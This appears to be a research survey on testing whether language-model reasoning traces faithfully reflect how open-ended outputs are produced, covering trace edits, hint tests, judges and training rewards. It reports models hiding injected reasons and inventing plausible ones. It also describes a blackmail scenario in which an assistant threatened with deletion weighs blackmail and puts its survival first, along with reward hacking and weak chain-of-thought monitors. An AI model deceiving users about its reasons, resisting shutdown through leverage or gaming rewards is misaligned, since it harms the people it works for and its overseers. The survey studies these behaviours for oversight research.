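# Verifying the faithfulness of reasoning in open-ended text generation

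## What is faithful reasoning, and what changes when there is no fixed answer?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the text the user then receives is the output. People read traces to learn why a model answered as it did, and safety researchers read them for signs of intended misbehaviour. Both uses work best when the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the output.

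Researchers developed most methods for checking faithfulness for questions with a short correct answer, such as exam questions and arithmetic. But people also ask models for advice, summaries and stories. These open-ended tasks have many acceptable outputs and no answer key, so methods that count right or changed answers do not apply to them directly.

### How training shapes a trace

Given a prompt x, the model first samples a trace z from p(z | x) and then samples an output o from p(o | x, z). Because the output depends on x as well as on z, the model can produce it directly from the prompt without using the trace.

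On hard problems, a model has less room to reason outside its written trace, z. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, later layers can pass results back to earlier layers only through written tokens. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of serial steps must pass through the trace, which works as a kind of memory. They add that a model may also think aloud out of habit, when the task does not require it. A model giving advice about a runny nose is probably thinking aloud out of habit, so the architecture does not guarantee that z contains the reasoning behind the advice.

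Reinforcement learning trains a model that can write reasoning traces to write useful ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A template specifies one pair of tags for the model's reasoning and another for its answer. A simple program then checks the answer by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against test cases. A smaller check rewards correct use of the tags. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses these scores to update the model.

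GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt (DeepSeek used 16) and gives each response i a reward rᵢ. It then computes an advantage for each:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as the value of a response relative to the others from the same prompt. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. To keep training stable, the method clips how much an update can gain from shifting a response's probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. If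 all 16 responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt provide no training signal.

The advantage applies to the whole response, including the trace, although the reward, called an outcome reward, depends only on the answer. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace under such training to the model's internal activations, because nobody supervises the trace and optimization shapes it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. DeepSeek's first model trained this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition, but nothing in the training loop measures whether z describes how the model got to o.

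### Faithfulness and its neighbours

The usual definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. They also rejected human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers are left with indirect evidence from proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that validating them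 is still an open problem.

Plausible reasoning is easily mistaken for faithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned about hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 tries. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 tries, and in the printed example it argued that "south of" has little meaning between continents. Each argument is plausible on its own, but together they suggest that something other than geography determined the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their test as a measure of behavioural faithfulness, and they regard passing such a test as necessary but not sufficient for real faithfulness.

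Faithfulness is also distinct from correctness. On hard mathematics problems, the same researchers found models reaching correct conclusions through a step that the model itself, when prompted separately, classified as illogical, without acknowledging the shortcut in the trace. Conversely, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. For example, if a model adds two numbers incorrectly in its trace and uses that sum in its answer, the trace is faithful despite the error.

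Grounding causes more confusion, because many papers call it "faithfulness". A statement is grounded when the source documents support it. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, tested a small reasoning model on questions about news articles and used language models to check each text against the article. The article supported 67.4% of the answers, but only 6% of the traces were free of unsupported sentences. That figure rose to 39% when they counted only the sentences most relevant to the answer. They call the unsupported sentences "faithfulness hallucinations". Yet if a model misreads the article, writes the misreading down and reasons from it, its trace is ungrounded but faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. If it copies a sentence from the article while answering from memory, the trace is grounded but unfaithful. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), on models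 that search for documents before answering, likewise uses "information-think faithfulness" for agreement between the retrieved text and the reasoning. When a paper reports a faithfulness reward, it helps to check whether the reward compares the trace with documents or with the model.

### Why monitorability needs separate evidence

Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour, so it depends on the reader as well as the trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail: the trace lacks the relevant information, the information is there but hard to understand, or the trace is clear and the reader still gets it wrong. Only the first has much to do with faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility and coverage but not faithfulness.

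Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested the inference in both directions. In one study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security holes in code. Neutralizing a direction in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning step had a real counterpart inside the model. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the model's analyses, given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. Their grades matched the human ones 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case, the jury accepted a coherent but technically false argument that null characters hidden in a string would cause a memory overflow.

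The other study used multiple-choice questions with a note that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitor correctly identified whether the model had switched to the expert's option in all 22 test cases. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the trace did not improve accuracy. Seven attempts to locate a compact mechanism for the switch inside the model failed. About 73% of the traces mentioned the expert, but a mention does not establish how the endorsement affected the answer.

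The first study is the weaker of the two. The causal effect it reports on verdicts is borderline (p = 0.051), and grading a security analysis is harder than noticing what a model is doing. Li and colleagues accept that newer models would probably make better monitors. Their main point still holds, because a better monitor could detect more, but the link between trace and computation would remain untested.

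### A patient and a claim about duration

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from a Taiwanese health website. In one example, a patient reports having had persistent nasal discharge and frequent sneezing for over three months. Suppose a model recommends seeing an ear, nose and throat specialist, and its trace includes the sentence "The duration decides this: three months is too long for a cold." What would make that sentence a true account of how the model reached its recommendation?

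The most natural test is to change the prompt. Replacing "three months" with "three days", and changing nothing else, should change the recommendation, perhaps to rest and fluids. Removing the sneezing should have less effect, because "decides" is a stronger claim than "plays a part".

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines faithfulness more strictly, as answer-relevant information passing from the prompt through the trace to the answer. The test here is to leave x alone, rewrite the sentence in z to say three days, and see whether the advice changes to match. Nwadike and colleagues propose much the same test, changing a step that should matter and checking that the output changes too. Li and colleagues instead look inside the model, and count a reasoning step as faithful only if the activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output.

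One of these conditions can hold without the other. The duration might affect the advice directly from the prompt, in which case the sentence is an accurate report but did not influence the advice. The reverse also happens. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had a model pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its trace gave the show's fame as the reason. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The trace very likely influenced the story, since it named the show before the story began, but the show's fame was at best a secondary reason for the choice.

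The prompt edit can also miss a factor the model used. If the sneezing alone would have led the model to recommend a specialist, shortening the duration won't change the advice, even if the model did use the duration. Still, for a patient who wants to know why they got this advice, the prompt edit comes closest to testing what the sentence plainly means. Someone who relies on traces to expose a model's computation has more reason to care about how the model reached the advice.

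### What goes missing without an answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg also excluded gold labels from tests of faithfulness, arguing that a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one. The definition therefore still applies when there is no answer key, but faithfulness becomes harder to measure and to train for.

The common tests count changed answers. Hint tests add a cue to the prompt, truncation tests cut the trace short, and both make it easy to see an answer change from option B to option C. The patient's advice has no fixed options to compare. In Limpijankit and colleagues' formal account, a person who has read an explanation can at most narrow the space of all outputs to a set of likely ones. A researcher can instead choose one feature of the output and measure how often it occurs. Karvonen and colleagues do this over 30 responses per prompt, and treat an edit as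 having changed the behaviour if the feature's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points. But this can miss changes in other features. For example, if a shorter duration removes the suggestion of an allergy test but leaves the referral in place, a count of referrals will not detect the effect.

Differences in wording add noise when comparing outputs. "See an ENT doctor" and "I would book an appointment with an ear, nose and throat specialist" give the same advice, and a model that samples its words may produce either from the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues found that trivial edits changed the protagonist's name from Sarah to Anna in some stories, and they excluded such cases from their evaluation. Comparing meaning instead requires a person or another model to read the outputs, and either can make mistakes. When Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo split explanations into single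 claims, human annotators found the result accurate 96% of the time for news summaries and 57% for medical advice.

Training loses its automatic check because no program can mark the advice as correct, so the first step of the GRPO loop can't score it reliably. For general prompts, DeepSeek trained reward models, which are networks that predict human preferences. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer use risked teaching the model to exploit the reward models' flaws. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which dependable reward models are hard to build. The helpfulness reward model also scored only the final text, so even a perfect version would have given no direct information about the trace.

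A training reward for faithful traces on such tasks therefore needs another basis, which could be a reference text, such as the reply a doctor wrote to this patient. Traces that make the doctor's reply more probable under the model would receive a higher reward. But that reply is only one of many good ones, so a sound trace that leads to different advice could receive a lower reward.

A trace can also be judged against the model's own output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a trace for carrying information about the output that followed it. They estimate this information by comparison with the other responses in the same GRPO group. This method doesn't need a doctor, but it also doesn't measure whether the advice is good.

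The remaining check is to have another reader, either a person or a second model, read the reasoning and predict what the model would tell a slightly different patient. Limpijankit and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 Turbo's step-by-step explanations. For altered news articles, 81% of what the explanation led a reader to expect appeared in the model's summary, compared with 51% in its answers to altered medical questions.

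## How can one test whether the reasoning shaped a free-form output?

An intervention test changes one thing and compares what the model writes before and after the change. Researchers can alter the reasoning trace, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues did in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and replacing traces with filler. Researchers can also add a cue to the prompt and see whether the trace mentions it, as Turpin, Michael and colleagues did in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Lanham and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, so they only had to check whether the model picked a different option.

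### What can replace a changed answer

Because wording varies from sample to sample, a researcher compares many outputs written after the original trace z with many written after an altered trace z′. The simplest measure is how often a named element appears:

effect = P(element | x, z) − P(element | x, z′)

For the patient with nasal discharge, the element could be the referral to a specialist.

A judge can compare whole texts instead. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) used this method on single sentences of a trace. It deleted one sentence, had the model rewrite a later one, and had a judge rate whether the old and new versions meant the same. Ratings of 2 or lower counted as a change, ratings of 8 or higher counted as no change, and those in between were excluded. A judge could rate two pieces of medical advice the same way. The researcher would also need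 ratings for pairs of outputs from the same unaltered trace, to know how much the advice varies by chance.

A likelihood measure needs neither a judge nor new samples. It keeps the original output o fixed and measures how much less probable that output becomes under the altered trace:

drop = log p(o | x, z) − log p(o | x, z′)

Measuring how an edit to the reasoning changes the probability of an output can detect effects too small to change what the user receives. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small models as agents that manage log files, some of them locked. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, changing a file's status to "unlocked" in a finished reasoning trace added 4.2 to the log-probability of the command to move that file. If the logarithms are natural, the command became about 67 times as probable. Yet none of these edits led the model to move the file.

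The measure is harder to interpret for long texts because it depends on exact wording. If the altered trace leads to the same referral in different words, the original wording still becomes less probable, and the drop looks like a change in the advice.

### Cutting the trace short

Lanham and colleagues cut each reasoning trace after every sentence and had the model answer from what was left. Their model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters, whose traces averaged four sentences. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences made no difference to the answer, and Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post hoc. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter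 model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Models seem to depend on the trace most when they can't answer well without it, so traces written for simple advice are likely to change little.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, adapted the test to free text by reducing each response to one property, namely whether it refuses the request. They gave four open models harmful and harmless prompts, cut the traces at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, and sampled eight responses from each cut trace. Four classifier models labelled the responses. If a share q of the eight are refusals, the variability of the outcome is

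4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 in every model. A single dissenting response out of eight gives 0.44, so more than half of these cut traces must have produced eight matching labels. Many full traces looked undecided, with one sentence leaning towards refusal and a later one towards compliance. But about 74% of these changes of direction came when at least 95% of sampled responses already fell on one side.

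The trace can still be true when agreement comes early, because its first fifth may contain the consideration that decided the outcome. Lanham and colleagues also point out that post hoc reasoning can be faithful. The refusal label doesn't cover the rest of the response, so testing the patient's advice would require a separate count for each feature.

### Planting or correcting a mistake

In Lanham and colleagues' second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include an error, and the original model continued from the altered trace. In a problem about television ownership, 24% became 20%. The original model carried the error through to a result of 6% and picked a different option. Changing "three months" to "three days" in the patient's trace is the same kind of test, with the referral rate as the measure.

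The result of an edit test depends heavily on how one treats the text after the edit. *Computation, Not Memory* made its edits after the model had finished its plan, so the edited facts could not influence the plan. One edited trace listed a file called alpha.log as unlocked but still concluded that "the only unlocked file is report.txt", and the model acted on that conclusion. Letting the model continue from the edit, as Lanham and colleagues did, avoids this problem but lets the model correct the error. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead deletes everything after the corrupted step, so that no later text can repeat or repair it. It also keeps only questions that the model originally answered correctly, a filter that is unavailable for open-ended tasks.

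*Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (Bao and Carpuat, 2026) takes the opposite approach and corrects errors already in the reasoning. Translation is a useful middle case because a sentence can have many acceptable translations, while others are clearly wrong. A judge model found at least one error in 73% of Qwen3-8B's traces across seven target languages. In one Spanish example, the trace translated a chick's down as *plumilla*, a pen nib, instead of *plumón*, and the final translation contained the same error. Bao and Carpuat tried small corrections, such as hedging or deleting the faulty sentence, and much stronger ones. The small corrections had little effect on translation quality. The strong ones removed more of the errors but had mixed effects on quality.

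They conclude that reasoning in translation has limited faithfulness, but there are other explanations. If the model wrongly associates "down" with *plumilla*, that association can cause the error in both the trace and the translation. Deleting the sentence from the trace leaves the association in place, so the error can persist even though the sentence reported the association accurately. Some of the supposed errors were also not errors. Bilingual annotators confirmed 93% of a sample for Urdu but only 50% for Spanish, and correcting a step that was already sound should not change the translation. Checking whether *plumilla* disappears would also be a better test than scoring the whole translation, because an edit to one word may barely affect the overall score.

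### Replacing the trace with filler

Writing a trace gives a model more computation before it answers, which might help regardless of the words in the trace. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with dots, up to the length of the original trace. Accuracy did not improve over having no trace, so the extra computation alone could not explain the benefit of reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses the same test alongside truncation and planted mistakes, again on questions with fixed answers.

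Free-form outputs have no answer key, so a researcher can't measure accuracy but can compare outputs written after the real trace, after dots and after no trace. If the outputs often include a referral after the real trace, and equally rarely in the other two sets, the words in the trace made the difference. Measuring the likelihood of the finished text is riskier, because a trace for a story may contain a draft of the story. Replacing that draft with dots will make the finished text far less probable, which would show strong dependence on the trace even if its reasons for the plot had no effect.

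Filler also replaces every sentence of the reasoning at once, so the test can't identify which one mattered. Models rarely see long rows of dots in training, and Lanham and colleagues suggest this unfamiliarity may be why accuracy fell slightly on some tasks as the rows grew longer.

### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues biased the worked examples in a prompt towards a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues' summary, the model's answers followed the bias, but its traces contained other reasons. Later versions of the test often use a plain cue, such as a note that a professor favours option B. The researcher runs each question with and without the cue, keeps the cases in which the cue changed the answer, and checks whether the trace includes the cue as a reason for the answer.

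An open-ended version of the test needs a cue that favours something countable. Suppose the patient adds that a friend swears by acupuncture, and acupuncture then appears in 60% of replies instead of 5%. The remark clearly had an effect, and a judge can check whether the reasoning traces acknowledge it. But roughly one in twelve of the replies that recommend acupuncture would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which, so a trace that leaves out the friend isn't necessarily unfaithful. The judge also needs a rule for what counts as acknowledging influence, since mentioning the friend is not enough.

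### Thought Injection

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, combined the two designs by putting the hint into the trace. They wrote 50 subjective questions, each with an item that nearly always appears in the answer, such as Albert Einstein for "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Their method, Thought Injection, inserts a first-person thought about needing to leave that item out, and the model continues reasoning from there. The reason given is hatred of humans in the extreme hints and something milder in the plausible ones, for example that pseudoscientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name.

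DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B each answered every question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each kind of hint, for a total of 45,000 samples. In 30,000 follow-ups, Hao and colleagues asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. They counted an explanation as disclosure only if it gave the injected reason and presented it as the model's own. A judge model labelled the explanations, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of 500 explanations.

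| Model | Item included: no hint | Item included: extreme hint | Item included: plausible hint | Disclosure: extreme hint | Disclosure: plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The injected thoughts lowered inclusion by 56 to 93 percentage points, and inclusion also fell sharply in smaller runs with lists of three and eight items. Models that did not disclose the hint often invented a plausible-sounding reason, such as wanting scientists from a range of fields. Even this simple measure needs a rule for what counts as inclusion. For example, one printed answer leaves Einstein out of the top five but lists him under honourable mentions, and Hao and colleagues treat this as an omission.

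The disclosure rates are less certain than the inclusion rates because Hao and colleagues first say they asked the follow-up only when the item was missing, but later say they asked it after all 30,000 responses with a hint. If they asked it after all of them, DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% disclosure rate includes many responses that had listed the item and had no omission to explain. Its rate among real omissions could then be as high as 63%. For extreme hints, the same correction gives at most 7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20% for Qwen3-235B, so disclosure is low in either case.

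It also matters whether the model could still see its trace when it explained itself. Chat software often removes earlier reasoning before the next turn, and a model without its trace could only guess at its reasons from the list. Hao and colleagues do not say whether they kept the trace, but they probably did. Both of their full sample conversations include it, and in one, DeepSeek-R1 recalls its "earlier decision to exclude Einstein purely out of personal resentment toward humanity". Qwen3-235B also gave the injected reason in 71% of follow-ups to plausible hints, which would be hard to do by guessing. So in at least some cases the model had the real reason in its context and gave the user a different one. Some of this non-disclosure may follow from the system prompt in the sample conversations, which tells the model that its reasoning is private and that users cannot see it without permission.

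The study's results are sometimes more favorable to traces than its title suggests. The trace contained the reason for the omission, and a monitor reading the trace would have found it. The model's later explanation was unfaithful, so asking a model to explain its output is a poor substitute for reading the trace.

### When an edit misleads

Thought Injection shows that text in a trace can steer an output. But each hint was an order to drop a named item, and a model can obey an order without weighing reasons. The experiment also doesn't show that naturally written traces mention every cause of the output. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found traces that steer the answer but leave out what biased it. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint about a professor's supposed opinion made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose a wrong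 option. For each question, they chose a trace that reached this option without mentioning the professor, and pasted longer and longer openings of it into a prompt without the hint. The model chose the professor's option more often as they pasted more of the trace, usually with no sudden jump. The hint seems to have biased many small steps in the reasoning. For example, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint.

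Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and regard it as genuine, though biased. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. That is reasonable if faithfulness means that the trace led to the answer. But a patient could not learn from such a trace whether a friend's remark had swayed the advice.

An output that doesn't change when the reasoning is edited is just as ambiguous, because the model may have noticed the error and recovered. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tried to separate open recovery from silent recovery. They planted flawed arguments in the traces of 12 open models, on seven tasks ranging from code to legal decisions. A model that rejected the planted argument had to identify what was wrong with it, or the response counted as inconsistent. The position taken in the reasoning or the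 answer also had to differ from the one the model took without the planted argument. By this standard, 49.7% of responses were unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent. Oddly, the second requirement means that a model still fails if it points out the flaw and returns to its original answer. All seven tasks have a fixed set of possible positions. A model giving advice can recover in part, for instance by keeping a referral but making it less urgent, and a judge would have to notice that.

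Models can also put back what an edit removed. Macar and colleagues studied this with a scenario in which an AI assistant reads that an executive plans to wipe it, and that the same executive is having an affair. Four open models decided what to do and wrote emails, and a judge sorted each response into one of six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. For each sentence in 20 blackmail traces per model, the researchers generated 100 new continuations from the point where the sentence had stood. They then compared the probability of each category a without the sentence, p′(a), with its probability p(a) when the sentence was there:

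effect = Σ p′(a) log [p′(a) / p(a)], summed over the six categories

The result is 0 if the mix of responses stays the same. When the researchers replaced a sentence but let its idea return later, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When they counted only continuations in which the idea never returned, sentences that formed the plan seemed more important than the rest. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003), although many readers would take them for the motive.

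The timing of an edit also matters. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired prompts with the opening of reasoning written for a different decision. This shifted which action the model preferred, but generally by less when the model was already confident (a rank correlation of −0.42). An edit late in a trace may therefore fail because earlier sentences have already determined the choice.

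Edited traces may also be unlike anything the model would write. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into blackmail traces. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's other traces barely changed the blackmail rate. The researchers then sampled continuations from the model at the same point and inserted ones that expressed the intended idea, and some of these eliminated blackmail. The selected sentences may have carried more than the intended idea, which could account for part of the difference. Still, the effect depends on the edit as well as on the trace, so a handwritten edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that the trace doesn't matter. Hao and colleagues' hints were artificial too but had enormous effects, probably because they gave a direct order before the model had settled on its list.

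One remedy is to make edits blend in. *LIFT* (2025) replaces a step with an irrelevant fact from the same domain, which the model first rewrites in the style of the original step. Models seem to be poor at spotting such changes. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that four open models detected edited traces only modestly better than chance, even after a warning. They did better with irrelevant inserted steps. On one set of exam questions, models that knew about the insertion located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. However, poor detection does not make an edit a fair test, because an edit can fit badly enough to lose its effect without the model reporting it. Napa and colleagues also could not test the leading proprietary models, whose developers do not let outsiders write into the trace.

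Most of this evidence comes from outputs that are short or easy to sort. Few published experiments, if any, edit the trace behind an essay, a story, a piece of advice or a conversation. Karvonen and colleagues' story experiments changed the prompt, not the trace. Lists, refusals, emails and translations are the nearest substitutes, and Hao and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to open-ended writing. One obstacle is the number of outputs required. At Macar and colleagues' rate of 100 samples per sentence, testing one 50-sentence trace takes 5,000 outputs, and if those are essays, a judge has to read every one.

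## Can a judge or a probe tell faithful reasoning from a plausible story?

A judge takes less compute than an intervention test because another language model reads the prompt, the trace and the output once and scores the reasoning. Researchers have used these scores to measure faithfulness and to reward models during training.

Judges usually check whether the trace agrees with the output. Reasoning towards a referral, for example, shouldn't end in advice to stay at home. Judges also usually check whether the prompt or source documents support the trace, and whether each step follows from earlier ones without gaps or contradictions.

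### Two traces that read equally well

Suppose the model answers the patient with nasal discharge twice. It recommends a specialist both times but writes a different trace:

- "The duration decides this: three months is too long for a cold, so a specialist should look for the cause."
- "The sneezing decides this: frequent sneezing suggests an allergy, so a specialist should test for one."

Both traces agree with the recommendation, use facts the patient gave, and reach their conclusion in a sensible order, so a judge has no reason to mark either down. Suppose a researcher edits the prompt and finds that the model recommends a specialist in 90% of replies to the original message, 15% when the symptoms have lasted three days, and 88% when the patient doesn't mention sneezing. The second trace is then probably wrong about what decided the advice, but the judge doesn't see those percentages.

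Another model could have the opposite sensitivities and write the same two traces. A judge's score depends only on the text, so it has the form J(x, z, o) and must be the same for both models, although a different trace is accurate for each. A judge with some medical knowledge might score the first trace higher because duration is the better reason for a referral, but that score would measure the quality of the medical reasoning rather than its faithfulness. Information about how language models usually behave could make a judge more accurate than chance, but it would not provide evidence about this particular trace.

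*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this point. A detector that uses only a model's responses to a set of edits cannot distinguish two processes that respond identically to all of them, because identical inputs get identical scores. A better detector therefore can't solve the problem, but using a new kind of edit or examining the model's internals might.

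### Why judges do well on a benchmark anyway

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 detection methods on more than 1,000 traces from four models answering questions on logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Judges generally did best. On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, a judge that assessed the whole trace reached an F1 score of 77.7 out of 100. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. Planting mistakes in the trace scored 47.9, and cutting it short scored 48.6. But on biomedical questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same judge scored only 42.5, while removing steps scored 66.7.

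These scores measure agreement with human labels. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so their two annotators, both experts on language model reasoning, looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. The most common signs were skipped steps (24%) and explanations that selected only convenient evidence (20%). The annotators worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, which partly explains their high final agreement.

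The judges therefore read the same text as the annotators and looked for much the same signs. It isn't surprising that they matched the labels better than intervention tests, which ignore how a trace reads and measure what happens when it changes. If a trace looks sound to the annotators but the answer doesn't depend on it, a test that detects this is marked wrong.

The labels also correlate somewhat with whether the answer is correct. By Shen and colleagues' counts, the annotators judged 52% of traces with wrong answers to be unfaithful, compared with 23% of traces with right answers. Models may rationalize more when they don't know the answer. But annotators may also find flaws more easily when the conclusion is wrong, and a flawed step can still be faithful, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that looked for errors step by step matched the labels less well than the whole-trace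 judge in 14 of 16 comparisons.

A judge's score, even as a measure of visible signs, depends on which model wrote the trace. On questions about common misconceptions, the whole-trace judge scored 76.1 on traces from Qwen2.5-7B but 50.9 on traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although random guessing scored 34.8 on both. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful traces. If so, judging gets harder as models improve, unless judges improve as quickly.

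### When the score becomes a reward

Rewarding a model for its traces changes how it writes them, so it can learn to write whatever scores well. *Beyond Correctness* introduces *VERITAS*, a training method that shows both the benefit and the risk of such rewards. It trains search agents, which alternate between thinking, searching and reading retrieved documents before they answer. *Beyond Correctness* defines three scores for these agents. A search passes if the preceding thought motivates it, a thought passes if it draws properly on the documents just retrieved, and the answer passes if the last thought supports it.

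They trained on only two of these, because existing agents already did well on searches. The full reward was

R = correctness + 0.05 × (documents–thought score) + 0.02 × (thought–answer score)

To score thoughts cheaply, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on most of them to reproduce the labels. That model agreed with one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples. The thought–answer score only checked whether the answer's exact words appeared in the last thought. That can work when the answer is a name or a date, but not when it is an essay, because there is no short string to search for.

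Training with both scores raised the documents–thought score from 0.734 to 0.853 on general question answering and from about 0.51 to 0.57 on questions that require combining several facts. The same 14-billion-parameter model supplied the training reward and the evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce text that this model scores highly. Accuracy, a more independent check, rose from 43.1% to 44.5% across seven sets of questions.

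In a version that rewarded only correctness and the use of documents, the researchers introduced the documents–thought score after the first pass through the training data. When they applied it from the start instead, the score ended higher (0.766 instead of 0.697) but accuracy ended lower (43.3% instead of 44.7%). They regard this as reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without doing the task better.

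One comparison model, an agent trained with an extra reward for correct formatting, answered 43.6% of questions correctly but scored only 0.363 for using documents in its thoughts. After retrieving documents, it often went straight to its next query without discussing them. A reader learns little from such a trace, but it contains no false claim about the documents. VERITAS measures grounding in the retrieved documents and agreement between thought and answer. It doesn't measure the process that produced the answer, which would require something like changing a retrieved fact and checking whether the answer changes too.

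Even agreement depends on how one measures it. On one set of questions, a judge approved 36% of the searches by an agent called DeSA-3B, while a model trained to detect whether one text implies another approved 64%. Each search was a single query, and scoring whether a page of reasoning supports an essay leaves more room for disagreement.

Two separate 2026 methods share the name FaithRL. Both reward supported steps, but they define support differently.

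Nie and colleagues designed their reward for small reasoning models that answer questions about a supplied text. When the answer is correct, each sentence of the trace receives +1 if a separate detection model judges that the text supports it and −1 if not. When the answer is wrong, the whole response receives the answer's reward. The method also cuts the trace at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from the supported part. The two versions share an opening, so the difference in their rewards applies to the sentences after the cut. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of answers that the text supported rose from 66% to 80%, averaged over five datasets.

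This reward measures grounding, and another of Nie and colleagues' experiments shows why that can conflict with faithfulness. They took unsupported sentences from traces that still reached a correct answer and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 59% of these questions incorrectly. That figure is inflated because, for each case, the researchers kept whichever of five questions caused the most errors. The questions may also have suggested the mistake. But if a sentence reflected a real misreading, training the model to leave it out helps only if the misreading disappears too.

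Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, use questions for which the dataset lists the facts needed to answer. A step counts as supported only if it relies on those facts, so a true but irrelevant statement fails. Their method changes how strongly training reinforces each step:

| Response's advantage | Supported step | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | full reinforcement | reinforcement × α |
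| Zero or negative | penalty × α | full penalty |

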